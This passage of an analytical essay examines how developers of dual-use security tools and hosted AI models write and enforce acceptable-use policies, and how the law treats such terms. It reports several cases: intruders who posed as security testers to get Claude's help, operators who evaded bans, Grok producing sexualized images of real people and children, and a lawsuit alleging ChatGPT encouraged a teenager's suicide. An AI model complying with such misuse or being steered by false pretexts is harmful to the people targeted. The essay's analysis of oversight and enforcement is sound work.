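Some attackers seem likely to switch tools in any case, since Sliver is free and they don't need to find a cracked copy. A healthcare security specialist quoted in Health-ISAC's *Microsoft Teams Up to Take Legal Action Against Cybercriminals* expected court orders like this one to bring only "some relief" until criminals changed their tactics and servers. After the booter takedowns, customers similarly found other ways to attack within weeks.

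Cobalt Strike was still among the ten most common malware families in the first half of 2026, according to Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026).

### The argument over free publication

The availability of Sliver is part of a longer disagreement among security professionals about whether anyone should publish powerful attack tools for free.

Critics argue that publishing penetration-testing tools saves criminals work. Elastic explains that Shellter spares testers the constant development needed to keep ahead of antivirus products. A free tool with the same abilities would save everyone that work, including people who could not have written the tool themselves. An "authorized use only" notice doesn't change this, and the developer has no customer to investigate when the tool is misused. Free tools can also weaken other vendors' controls. Fortra vets buyers of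 Cobalt Strike, but an attacker who can't get it may be able to do the same job with Sliver.

Supporters reply that defenders need to practice against realistic attacks and many can't afford commercial tools. Publication also lets antivirus companies study the code. Recorded Future notes that open code can sometimes make remote-access trojans (programs that secretly control someone else's computer) easier to detect. The same reasoning applies to testing tools, although a skilled attacker can modify open code until antivirus products no longer recognize it.

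Supporters can also point out that criminals get restricted tools anyway. Besides Cobalt Strike and Shellter, Recorded Future names two closed commercial tools, Venom Software and Brute Ratel C4, that leaked and circulated on crime forums. Brute Ratel first appeared in 2020, and a cracked version was available by 2022, according to Spamhaus.

This list of failures makes vetting look worse than it is, because researchers who study criminals' servers will mostly find the commercial tools that leaked. A product whose vendor had kept it away from criminals for ten years would not appear on the list. To measure how often vetting fails, researchers would need to list all vetted tools and find what proportion leaked within, say, five years.

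The evidence on which tools attackers choose gives some support to each side, and suggests that attackers care more about how well a tool works than about whether its developer wanted them to have it. They do use what developers publish. Most of the 20 testing tools with the most control servers in 2025 were wholly or partly open source, and Metasploit was second with more than 10% of the servers. Yet for years attackers favored pirated copies of Cobalt Strike over free alternatives. Recorded Future attributes this to Cobalt Strike's ease of use, its wide range of functions, attackers' familiarity with it, the long-standing availability of its leaked source code, and the difficulty defenders have in detecting and removing it.

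If that is right, a developer should ask how much better a new tool is than what criminals can already download. Vetting the buyers of another ordinary network scanner would inconvenience students and protect hardly anyone. A tool that can get past most antivirus products is a stronger candidate for vetting, because even a delay of a few months would give defenders time to prepare. The developer could use that time to share samples with antivirus companies, so that a copy would be less useful once it leaked.

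A developer can also publish only part of a tool. Shellter has a free version with fewer features and reserves its most advanced ways of avoiding detection for vetted customers. Metasploit also has a paid version, but the extra features are mainly for automation, reporting, teamwork and support, so anyone can still get the basic attack tool.

Developers disagree partly because the harms and benefits fall on different people. A free tool helps thousands of students a little but may contribute to one very expensive attack on a hospital. Nobody has good estimates of either effect, and counting servers can't provide them.

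### When the vendor can cut off a customer

Vetting is more effective when customers depend on the vendor after the sale. Paragon, a spyware company founded in Israel, says it sells its phone-hacking product, Graphite, only to democratic governments. That gives it far fewer customers than Cobalt Strike has, and governments need the company's continued cooperation to keep using such a product.

In January 2025 WhatsApp said Paragon's spyware had targeted about 90 of its users, including journalists. It notified Francesco Cancellato, the editor of an Italian news site, among others. Paragon later said it had ended its contracts in Italy because the authorities refused its offer of a way to check whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato. Italian officials gave a different account of how the contracts ended. A parliamentary committee found no evidence that Italy's intelligence services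 had targeted Cancellato.

Paragon could withdraw its product from a customer, which Fortra can't do with a cracked copy. But that power is of limited use to a vendor that can't see what the customer is doing. Paragon said it could not establish what had happened without the customer's help, and the first public warning came from WhatsApp, much as Shellter's came from Elastic.

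## Enforcing acceptable-use policies on hosted AI models

A company that hosts an AI model can cut customers off and, unlike Paragon, can also see what they are doing. It still has to write a rule that covers the misuse, detect a breach, confirm it, impose a penalty and stop the user from returning under another name, and its policy can fail at any of these steps.

### What the rules forbid

Providers have written such rules for years, and the rules vary a lot. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 different restrictions. Anthropic had 69 of them, OpenAI had 46, and the search company Perplexity had 12. All 30 policies banned illegal content. More of them expressly banned misinformation (26) than child sexual abuse material (21), and Klyman suspects that some developers were responding to political and reputational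 risk more than to harm.

A developer can forbid many uses without strictly enforcing the bans. Developers of downloadable models listed slightly more forbidden uses on average than developers of hosted ones (24.5 versus 20). One of Klyman's explanations is that a ban burdens a developer less when the developer can't enforce it.

Four current policies differ most in how precisely they describe cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy* (2026), and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, covers the chatbot Grok.

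| Provider | Cyberattacks | Sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Eight detailed bans, with an exception for security work the system's owner has authorized | Bans intimate images made without consent, tools for making them, and all sexually explicit content |
| OpenAI | Bans breaching another's system, including "malicious or abusive cyber activity" | Bans intimate content without consent, but has no general ban on sexual content for adults |
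| Google | Bans content that facilitates phishing, malware or disruption of services | Bans intimate images without consent and content made for pornography |
| SpaceXSI | Bans "hacking", espionage and phishing, without defining them | Bans undressing real people in images and pornographic likenesses, but has no general ban on sexual content for adults |

Anthropic's policy allows penetration testing if the client has agreed to it, which is the same condition as in sqlmap's notice. It is unclear whether "hacking" in SpaceXSI's policy includes hacking with permission. Google allows exceptions for purposes such as education or science, but a tester has to guess whether a particular job qualifies.

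Even a precise rule is hard to enforce, because a security tester and a thief can type the same request. Anthropic blocks some security work by default and lets users apply to its Cyber Verification Program for looser safeguards. This is similar to the vetting done by makers of commercial testing tools, with the advantage that Anthropic can keep monitoring users after approving them.

In November 2022, according to the change log in its policy, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead. Under the latest version, OpenAI again requires advance approval for some customers, including national security and law enforcement customers and companies that resell direct access to its models.

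### Finding a breach and confirming it

Providers use software to search for suspicious activity because nobody could read every conversation. The software can produce many false alarms even when it is very accurate. Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a model in a day and 1,000 of them break the policy. A detector that catches 90% of those, and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest, would produce 900 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would punish about 11 innocent users for each guilty one. (The figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever misuse is rare.)

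Providers also use human reviewers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns over time because automated systems may miss intent or nuance. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, also describes combining software with human review.

A plausible story can still fool reviewers. Anthropic's threat report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes intruders who told Claude, much as a genuine tester would, that they worked for a security firm and were doing defensive tests.

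Other misuse is hard to detect because each request is harmless. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people, probably in China, who posed as Americans on social media and asked ChatGPT for comic strips about rising electricity prices. Plenty of honest people might want such a comic, and the deception lay in who posted it. The operators also asked ChatGPT to edit work reports about keeping their fake accounts from being detected. Those requests were much more revealing, but more careful operators would have written the reports themselves.

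Victims can sometimes notice misuse that the provider missed. Google has a form for reporting that someone has used your likeness in its Gemini app without your consent. But victims can report only images they know about, and the form isn't a request to remove an image.

### Closing the account and keeping it closed

Providers can impose penalties milder than a ban. Google notifies users when it confirms a violation, and if they violate its policy repeatedly, it may restrict their use of its AI products or of their whole Google account. A user with years of email in that account has more to lose than one with a new chatbot account.

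Anthropic can throttle, suspend or terminate access, and its November 2026 policy added warnings as another option. A warning may be enough to stop someone who didn't know the rule, but a committed misuser learns from it that Anthropic has noticed.

Penalties can also fall on people who aren't misusing a model. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers comprehensive exemptions from their policies, so someone could lose an account for testing a model's safety. OpenAI and Google both let users appeal. Under Anthropic's policy, a blocked request isn't by itself evidence of a violation, which matters for security testers because they're likely to be blocked often.

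Keeping banned users out may be the hardest step. Anthropic forbids them to return through a new account, an existing one or somebody else's, but that rule helps only if Anthropic can recognize them. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so the Chinese operators in its June report had used VPNs, which hide a user's location. They had evaded that control before sending any forbidden requests.

### What providers disclose about enforcement

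Outsiders know much more about providers' rules than about how often providers enforce them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about disclosure. Five of the questions were about acceptable-use policies: who may use the model, which uses the company forbids, how it enforces the policy, how often it does so, and whether the rules differ by region.

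All 13 companies disclosed enough about permitted users and uses, which was worth 40% of the score for this topic. The differences come from the other three questions:

| Company | Disclosure about the acceptable-use policy | Disclosure about monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 57% |
| Google | 80% | 43% |
| OpenAI | 60% | 71% |
| xAI | 60% | 0% |

OpenAI and xAI each earned only one of the last three points on policy, so each must have disclosed too little about how it enforces its rules, how often, or both. Anthropic earned all three. The index measures what companies publish, so a company's score may not reflect how strongly it enforces its rules.

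The right-hand column covers matters such as reporting misuse incidents and letting outsiders report flaws. Judged only on whether it had published a policy, xAI looked about as open as OpenAI. xAI's score of zero on monitoring better predicted what happened with Grok a few weeks after the index came out.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 organizations. It similarly found that providers report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but that the prevalence of other misuse "remains unknown".

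### What banned users did next

OpenAI publishes detailed reports on some of the users it bans. The June report covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Most of the social media posts OpenAI found from these groups attracted little or no attention, and it placed the groups in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far an influence campaign spreads. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, describes a fake Israel-based think tank that also reached relatively small audiences.

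OpenAI's next report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, described one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles under false names, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

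The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. Losing ChatGPT may therefore have slowed their office work without much affecting the campaign.

The June report doesn't describe what the operators did after OpenAI closed their accounts, but earlier reports give some idea of what banned users can do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier disruption and was using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. It also describes a Russian-speaking operator who managed several accounts while trying to develop malware.

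Some users have an alternative before they are banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. The June report adds that China's strategy for such operations emphasizes Chinese open-weight models run on local machines.

These cases show that some people return or use other models, but not how many. OpenAI can recognize a returning user only if something links them to their earlier account. Without that link, it can't tell whether someone has quit or come back undetected.

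Counting bans doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 10,000 people misuse a model one year and the provider catches 10% of them, which gives 1,000 bans. The next year only 5,000 people misuse it, but the provider catches 30%, which gives 1,500 bans. Bans have risen by half even though misuse has halved. A provider could estimate misuse more accurately by having reviewers check a random sample of conversations, including ones the software did not flag. The reviewers would still miss misuse that looks harmless in a conversation, as the comic strips did.

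Providers also need to detect violations quickly. If detection takes weeks, the violator may finish the job before losing the account. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The users were trying to copy the model's abilities, not to attack anyone.

### Grok and the undressed photographs

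In early 2026, xAI changed its controls on Grok several times in less than two weeks, while its written policy stayed in force. These changes look like a natural experiment on which kinds of control work.

Users of the social network X could publicly ask Grok's account to edit a photograph, and many asked it to put women, and sometimes children, in revealing clothing. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on January 2 that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing. This violated xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which had prohibited sexualizing children for exactly a year. Common Sense Media (2026), which rates technology for families, traced the problem back to the summer of 2025.

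| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| January 2, 2025 | A policy takes effect that bans sexualizing children and pornographic likenesses |
| January 3, 2026 | Elon Musk warns that people who make illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as people who upload it |
| January 9 | xAI limits Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers |
| January 14 | xAI announces a technical block on editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users of X |
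| August 14 | A new policy expressly bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" |

The written policy did not prevent the images. One reason may be that its wording left a gap for images of adults, since a picture of a woman in a bikini isn't necessarily pornographic. But the ban on sexualizing children had no such gap, and Grok produced sexualized images of children too. The policy restricted what users could request, but Grok often complied when they ignored it.

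Grok kept producing sexualized images after Musk's warning. Bloomberg reported that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, monitored Grok's account for 24 hours on January 5 and 6 and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. Some users may have stopped after the warning, but there is no matching count from before it. More people were also learning what Grok could do from publicity about the scandal, which might have hidden a deterrent effect.

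A larger estimate also doesn't measure the effect of either the warning or the subscription limit. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days starting on December 29. This is a single total for a period with the warning in the middle and the subscription limit at the end. It also can't be compared directly with Oh's hourly figure, because the two counts used different definitions.

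The subscription limit reduced the number of people who could use the tool, required the remaining users to pay, and gave X payment details that might identify them. Any fall in abusive images could have come from one or more of these changes.

The technical block was the most direct measure, because it didn't depend on users caring about the rules. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes xAI's announcement, which refers to the Grok account on X. By then the company was also under pressure from governments. Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok the previous weekend (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and Britain's prime minister was threatening action. Users might also have become more cautious or lost interest at the same time.

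The problem persisted months later. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* quotes the deepfake expert Henry Ajder, who said that Grok still fell short of other mainstream tools. The platform hid when images were created and kept new ones private by default, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether an image predated the block or how much misuse had moved out of public view.

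To separate the effects of these steps, xAI would need to publish daily counts of requests for such images, refusals and completed images, both on X and in the separate Grok app. If completed images fell while requests stayed level, the block was probably responsible. If requests fell after January 3 but before the subscription limit, the warning would be a plausible cause, especially if requests fell less where few people had heard about it.

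### The policy or the filter?

The Grok case illustrates Klyman's distinction between an acceptable-use policy, which governs users, and a model behavior policy, which determines what the model will do. People often call both "the policy". A refusal can stop someone who has never read the rules. In OpenAI's June case, ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying, and the refusal did not depend on whether the operators knew that harassment was forbidden.

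Filters, trained refusals and monitoring could all continue if a provider deleted its policy page, so not all the misuse they prevent can be credited to the written rules.

But a policy's text may influence how developers build their models. Klyman notes that developers often remove material from training data because it relates to forbidden uses, and that many train their models to refuse requests that would break the policy. A written policy could therefore reduce misuse by guiding the company's engineers, even if hardly any users read it. Engineers could also work from an internal document, so this isn't a reason to make users agree to a policy.

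The public text is more clearly useful when a provider closes an account, because the provider can point to a term the customer accepted. It also lets a company check whether a planned product is allowed before building it. Klyman expects policies to influence companies, which try to avoid legal risk, but to have little effect on the average individual's behavior. That seems likely, but Klyman compared the policies and did not measure how people behaved.

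Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it had simplified the policy's language and made the examples clearer without changing how it enforced the rules. If Google had compared forbidden requests before and after the rewrite, it could have estimated the effect of the wording with enforcement held constant. Most policy changes don't allow this comparison. Anthropic said in *Usage policy update* (2025) that it had added a section on cyberattacks because its models' growing abilities had created new risks. Any later change in misuse could have come from the new rules, the more capable models or better detection.

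### Going to court over stolen access

Closing accounts works badly when the misuser is using someone else's. Microsoft accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of breaking into its customers' AI accounts and reselling the access. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), people used that access to make harmful material, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Banning the accounts alone would have cut off the customers while the group looked for more accounts to break into.

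Microsoft sued unnamed defendants in December 2024, and a court order let it seize a website important to the operation. In February 2025 the company named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft says some members of the group began blaming one another once the court papers became public.

Like the people who used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, these defendants were not customers, but the law against computer intrusion still applies to them. The infighting suggests that the lawsuit frightened some members, which a notice on a website might not have done. Microsoft's account describes disruption but doesn't measure whether people made fewer abusive images or made them with another tool.

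### When the customer is the Pentagon

Enforcement also depends on whether the provider or the user has more power. A provider risks little by closing a student's account, but a government that loses access can retaliate.

Anthropic's policy bans weapons development and many kinds of surveillance, but it lets the company agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. An earlier version had the same clause. The company could therefore negotiate with the Pentagon without giving up its rules for everyone else.

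In the failed negotiation, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). That label treats a supplier as a threat to national security.

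The courts have disagreed about this response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

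In September, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The same ability lets a provider enforce its acceptable-use policy. A military customer has reason to worry that a supplier could change or withdraw a model during an operation, even if the supplier promises not to. But a provider that gave up all such control would have only the customer's written promise to follow the policy, and no way to check whether the customer kept it.

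A provider also has less power to enforce its limits when customers can turn to other suppliers. SiliconANGLE reported in January that the Defense Department had announced it would start using Grok in military systems, the same week xAI was dealing with the scandal over its images. OpenAI allows national security work that it has reviewed and approved, subject to rules on human judgment and domestic surveillance. If one provider refuses a use that another permits, the refusal may exclude the first provider from the work without preventing the use. If several major providers insisted on the same limit, the government would have fewer alternatives, though it could still turn to an open-weight model.

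## What the terms do to legal liability

A provider can close an account without going to court. It needs a court only to get money from a misuser or an order that the misuser must obey, though a victim may also sue the provider. The provider's terms might bind the user and might protect the provider against the victim's claim, but either can happen without the other.

Suppose a security firm licenses an attack tool, promises to use it only with permission, and then uses it to steal a hospital's records. The firm has broken its promise to the developer. The hospital never agreed to the license, so the license can't take away the hospital's right to sue.

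### Breaking a promise or infringing a copyright

A developer can sue a misuser for breach of contract or copyright infringement. To win a contract claim, the developer has to show that the misuser agreed to the terms, and damages normally cover only the developer's own loss. If someone uses an image model to harass a neighbor, the developer may have no loss to recover.

A copyright owner can bring a claim against people who never agreed to the terms, such as users of cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. US courts can also award damages without proof of loss, up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful.

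| | Breach of contract | Copyright infringement |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the developer can sue | People who agreed to the terms | Anyone who copies the work without permission |
| What the developer must own | Nothing in particular | A copyright in the work |
| Usual damages | The developer's own loss | The developer's loss and the infringer's profits, or a sum within a range set by law |

Breaking a license term can be copyright infringement only if the term is a condition of the permission to copy. "You may copy this program provided that you credit its author" is a condition, and someone who leaves out the credit has copied without permission. A separate promise about behavior is a covenant, and breaking it is only a breach of contract.

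*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) cites two rulings on when breaking a license's terms infringes copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a case about free software for model railroads, a federal appeals court held that the license's terms were enforceable copyright conditions. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, another appeals court required a connection between the broken term and the rights that copyright protects. Players who ran the program broke Blizzard's rules, but they did not infringe its copyright just by doing so.

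Most use restrictions on AI models look more like Blizzard's rule than like a requirement to credit the author. Someone who uses Stable Diffusion to harass a neighbor copies and runs the model just as a lawful user does, and differs only in what they do with the pictures. A court could therefore treat the ban on harassment as a covenant, even in a carefully written license. Meta has a somewhat better argument with Llama, because the license lets the company terminate a user's permission, and anyone who keeps copying the model after that no longer has a license.

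### Can anyone own model weights?

Meta's argument still depends on a copyright in the model. Henderson and Lemley think developers probably don't have one in their models' weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model turns a request into an answer. US copyright law requires a human author, but an automated training process produces the weights. Copyright also doesn't protect functional things such as procedures, and the weights may just be a very long procedure.

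The human-author argument relies partly on Copyright Office guidance and a court decision about AI output, so applying them to model weights is an inference. Developers choose the data and the training method, and a court might find enough human authorship in those choices.

Developers could try to claim ownership of something other than the weights. They usually own the software that runs a model, but other programmers can easily write a replacement. Claiming the training data is awkward because developers mostly took it from other people and tend to argue in court that their models rarely store copies of it.

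In March 2023, after Llama's weights had spread beyond the people Meta had approved, the company sent takedown notices under US copyright law to websites hosting unofficial copies. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up as copies multiplied and some recipients contested the notices. Fortra had a stronger legal basis for acting against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, because copyright clearly covers ordinary program code.

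Without copyright, a developer has to rely mainly on contract, which creates two further problems. Federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would merely recreate a copyright, and courts disagree about how far this rule extends. A contract also binds only the people who made it. If a customer uses a model to generate malicious code and posts it on a forum, a stranger who downloads it has no agreement with the provider. Neither does someone who gets a model's weights from a friend.

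Henderson and Lemley conclude that many responsible AI licenses are probably unenforceable. They add that, to their knowledge, no model developer had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms by late 2024, despite obvious test cases such as people making sexual images with Stable Diffusion.

### Replies to the case against enforceability

The lack of lawsuits is weaker evidence than it seems. Developers may not sue because they can't identify the misuser, because the misuser has no money, or because a public trial would draw attention to what their model can do. They may also see little point in suing if they can close the misuser's account. Henderson and Lemley reply that large AI companies can afford lawyers, but that doesn't make it worthwhile to sue an anonymous harasser.

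Contract claims may also be stronger for bans on misuse than for other AI terms. Henderson and Lemley's objection about federal law mainly concerns restrictions on copying. Copyright law doesn't deal with harassment, so a promise not to harass people doesn't duplicate copyright protection. Henderson and Lemley also expect terms that bar customers from building competing models to do even worse in court than responsible-use terms.

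A legislature can also back a license term with law. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to make their licensees keep a model's ability to label its output. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the license within 96 hours. The Act itself also requires the licensee to stop using the system, so it hardly matters whether the developer owns a copyright. But most use restrictions have no such law behind them.

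Standard licenses like those Duan and colleagues drafted could help people who want to comply, but better drafting can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognize.

The terms of a hosted model probably bind a company that signs up for it, but the license of an open-weight model may not bind someone who gets a copy third-hand. Public authorities can still act against that person without relying on the license. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent.

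### When a victim sues the developer

Suppose an intruder uses an open code-writing model to break into a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The hospital must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused its loss. The disclaimer "Developers assume no liability" does not block this claim, because the hospital never agreed to it.

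US courts are often reluctant to hold a supplier responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime. This reluctance comes from negligence law, so it gives developers considerable protection whether or not they wrote a disclaimer.

A ban on misuse matters more as evidence that the developer took care. Judge Learned Hand proposed a simple test in 1947. A precaution is reasonable if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

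B < P × L

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone will use the model to cause a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. A filter that costs $60,000 a year and halves the risk would prevent $100,000 of expected loss, so leaving it out looks careless. If the developer has already added a notice that reduces the risk from 2% to 1.9%, the filter would still prevent $95,000. The notice makes almost no difference to whether the developer should have installed the filter. (Courts rarely have figures this precise, but they can reason in the same way.)

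The ban could even help the hospital, because a developer that forbids its users to write malware will find it hard to argue that it did not foresee that someone might try.

Product liability makes sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products, sometimes even if they were careful. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of US law, states that disclaimers do not bar claims for injuries to people from new products. It also says that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product, so developers may avoid these rules in some cases.

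A developer's terms seem most likely to help it when it is accused of aiding someone else's wrongdoing, because liability for aiding generally requires intent. A developer whose terms forbid hacking has at least some evidence that it did not want its customers to hack. But a court can weigh those terms against everything else the developer said and did.

### From Grokster to Cox

Grokster and StreamCast distributed free programs that people used to share files, mostly music and films they had no right to copy. The programs also had lawful uses, and the companies could not control the software once people had downloaded it. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that someone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that results.

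*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) describes the three kinds of evidence that persuaded the Court. The companies had pursued former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright owners had forced to close. They had not tried to develop filters, and their advertising revenue grew as more people used the software. The Court cautioned that the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself.

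According to the Court's opinion, Grokster also emailed warnings to some users after copyright owners complained, but it never blocked those users. The warnings did not outweigh the rest of its conduct. Similarly, if the developer of a hacking tool forbade criminal use but advertised to criminals, the ban would not outweigh the advertising.

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in favor of Cox, an internet provider that knew about misuse of its service. Sony and other record companies had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices of alleged infringement by its subscribers in 2013 and 2014, and a jury had ordered Cox to pay $1 billion. Cox's 13-step policy started with polite requests and ended with termination. In those two years, it cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

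All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, and that knowing some customers infringe is not enough. According to Ochoa, the majority recognized only two ways to prove intent. The copyright owner can show that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning the service has no substantial lawful use.

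The National Law Review notes that Cox's contract prohibited infringement, and the majority cited Cox's warnings and suspensions as signs that it had discouraged infringement. Those steps were useful evidence, but Cox might well have won without them, because the majority also held that failing to cut off infringers does not prove intent.

Dual-use tools have substantial lawful uses by definition, so their developers would benefit from the same reasoning if a copyright owner sued them. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* mentions generative AI services among the businesses that the decision could affect. But *Cox* is a copyright ruling and doesn't decide whether a developer was negligent, sold a defective product or helped commit a crime.

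Ochoa also objects that the Court treated a service like a product. Sony had no further contact with buyers after selling them video recorders, so it couldn't know which of them copied films illegally. Cox had a continuing relationship with particular subscribers and could cut them off. The provider of a hosted AI model is in Cox's position, and the developer of a downloadable one is closer to Sony's.

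### Sellers who pointed to their terms

Some people who sold attack tools and services have relied on their terms to protect them from prosecution. John Dobbs ran a booter called IPStresser under his own name for at least a decade. Krebs on Security (2023), a security news site, quotes a 2015 interview in which Dobbs called his terms of use "a legal document that protects us". His customers had to digitally sign a promise not to use the site illegally, which Dobbs considered better than the checkbox on most other booters.

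In December 2022 US prosecutors charged Dobbs with aiding and abetting computer intrusions. They said IPStresser had more than two million registered users and had launched 30 million attacks. He pleaded not guilty the following month. His terms did not prevent the charge, but we can't tell from a charge how a jury would have judged them.

The signature recorded a customer's promise but didn't establish that the customer owned the target or had the owner's permission. Allison Nixon, a security researcher, told Krebs that no terms of service could make a booter legal unless the operator verified who owned the target. Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge told Krebs on Security (2020) that lawful companies do sell this kind of testing, but only with several agreements in place, which customers don't get for ten dollars a month.

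According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a jury convicted Matthew Gatrel, who ran the booter DownThem, of three felonies in September 2021 after a nine-day trial, and a judge later sentenced him to two years in prison. An FBI agent's affidavit had described DownThem as a website for attacking "unwitting victims". Krebs on Security (2021) reports that Gatrel and his partner were also accused of selling lists of devices that other booters could use to strengthen their attacks. The verdict established that running a booter can be a crime, but Krebs's report of it mentions no defense based on terms of use, so the case isn't a direct test of Dobbs's theory.

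The NanoCore case shows more clearly how such a defense can fail. Taylor Huddleston sold NanoCore, a program for controlling other computers remotely, on a forum popular with inexperienced hackers. He said it was a legitimate tool and that he revoked the licenses of customers who boasted about using it illegally. He therefore claimed to be enforcing his rule, which goes well beyond issuing a disclaimer.

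Before Huddleston pleaded guilty, Krebs on Security (2017) quoted Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, who did not think prosecutors were trying to make selling remote-access tools illegal in itself. He expected the case to depend on intent and on who knew what and when.

Prosecutors then produced chat logs in which Huddleston routinely helped buyers work out how to secretly take over computers, Krebs on Security (2018) reports. In July 2017 he pleaded guilty and admitted intending his products for malicious use, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Pleads Guilty to Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2017). He received 33 months in prison, SecurityWeek reports.

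Colton Grubbs, who sold a similar program called LuminosityLink to more than 8,600 customers for $40 each, also pleaded guilty. The indictment accused him of recruiting people to answer questions from buyers who wanted undetected access to their victims' computers. In both cases, the customer support seems to have hurt the defendant's legal position more than the software did.

A ban on illegal use may still help an honest developer, despite these cases. Prosecutors choose cases with strong evidence of intent, and the public doesn't hear about developers they decide not to charge. A tool company that bans misuse, refuses to help with it and cuts off customers who admit to it has a much better defense than Huddleston had, though most of that defense would come from the refusals and cutoffs rather than the written ban.

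### When the user is the victim

OpenAI has relied on its terms in a different kind of case, in which the person who died was the user. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents.

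In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI blamed the death at least partly on Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. It noted that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. It also cited a clause under which people use ChatGPT at their own risk. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was designed to work.

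OpenAI's terms could matter more here than in a claim by a hospital, because Adam used the service under them. Courts often reduce or deny compensation when the injured person was partly at fault. However, the law generally lets minors cancel contracts, so his age may weaken any defense that depends on his agreement to the terms. In product liability, prohibiting a use doesn't necessarily protect a seller who could foresee it and design the product to guard against it.

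The parents' complaint makes the design argument by alleging that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). If that is true, the jury could compare a rule that a distressed teenager was likely to ignore with a safeguard that would have worked even if the teenager ignored the rule.

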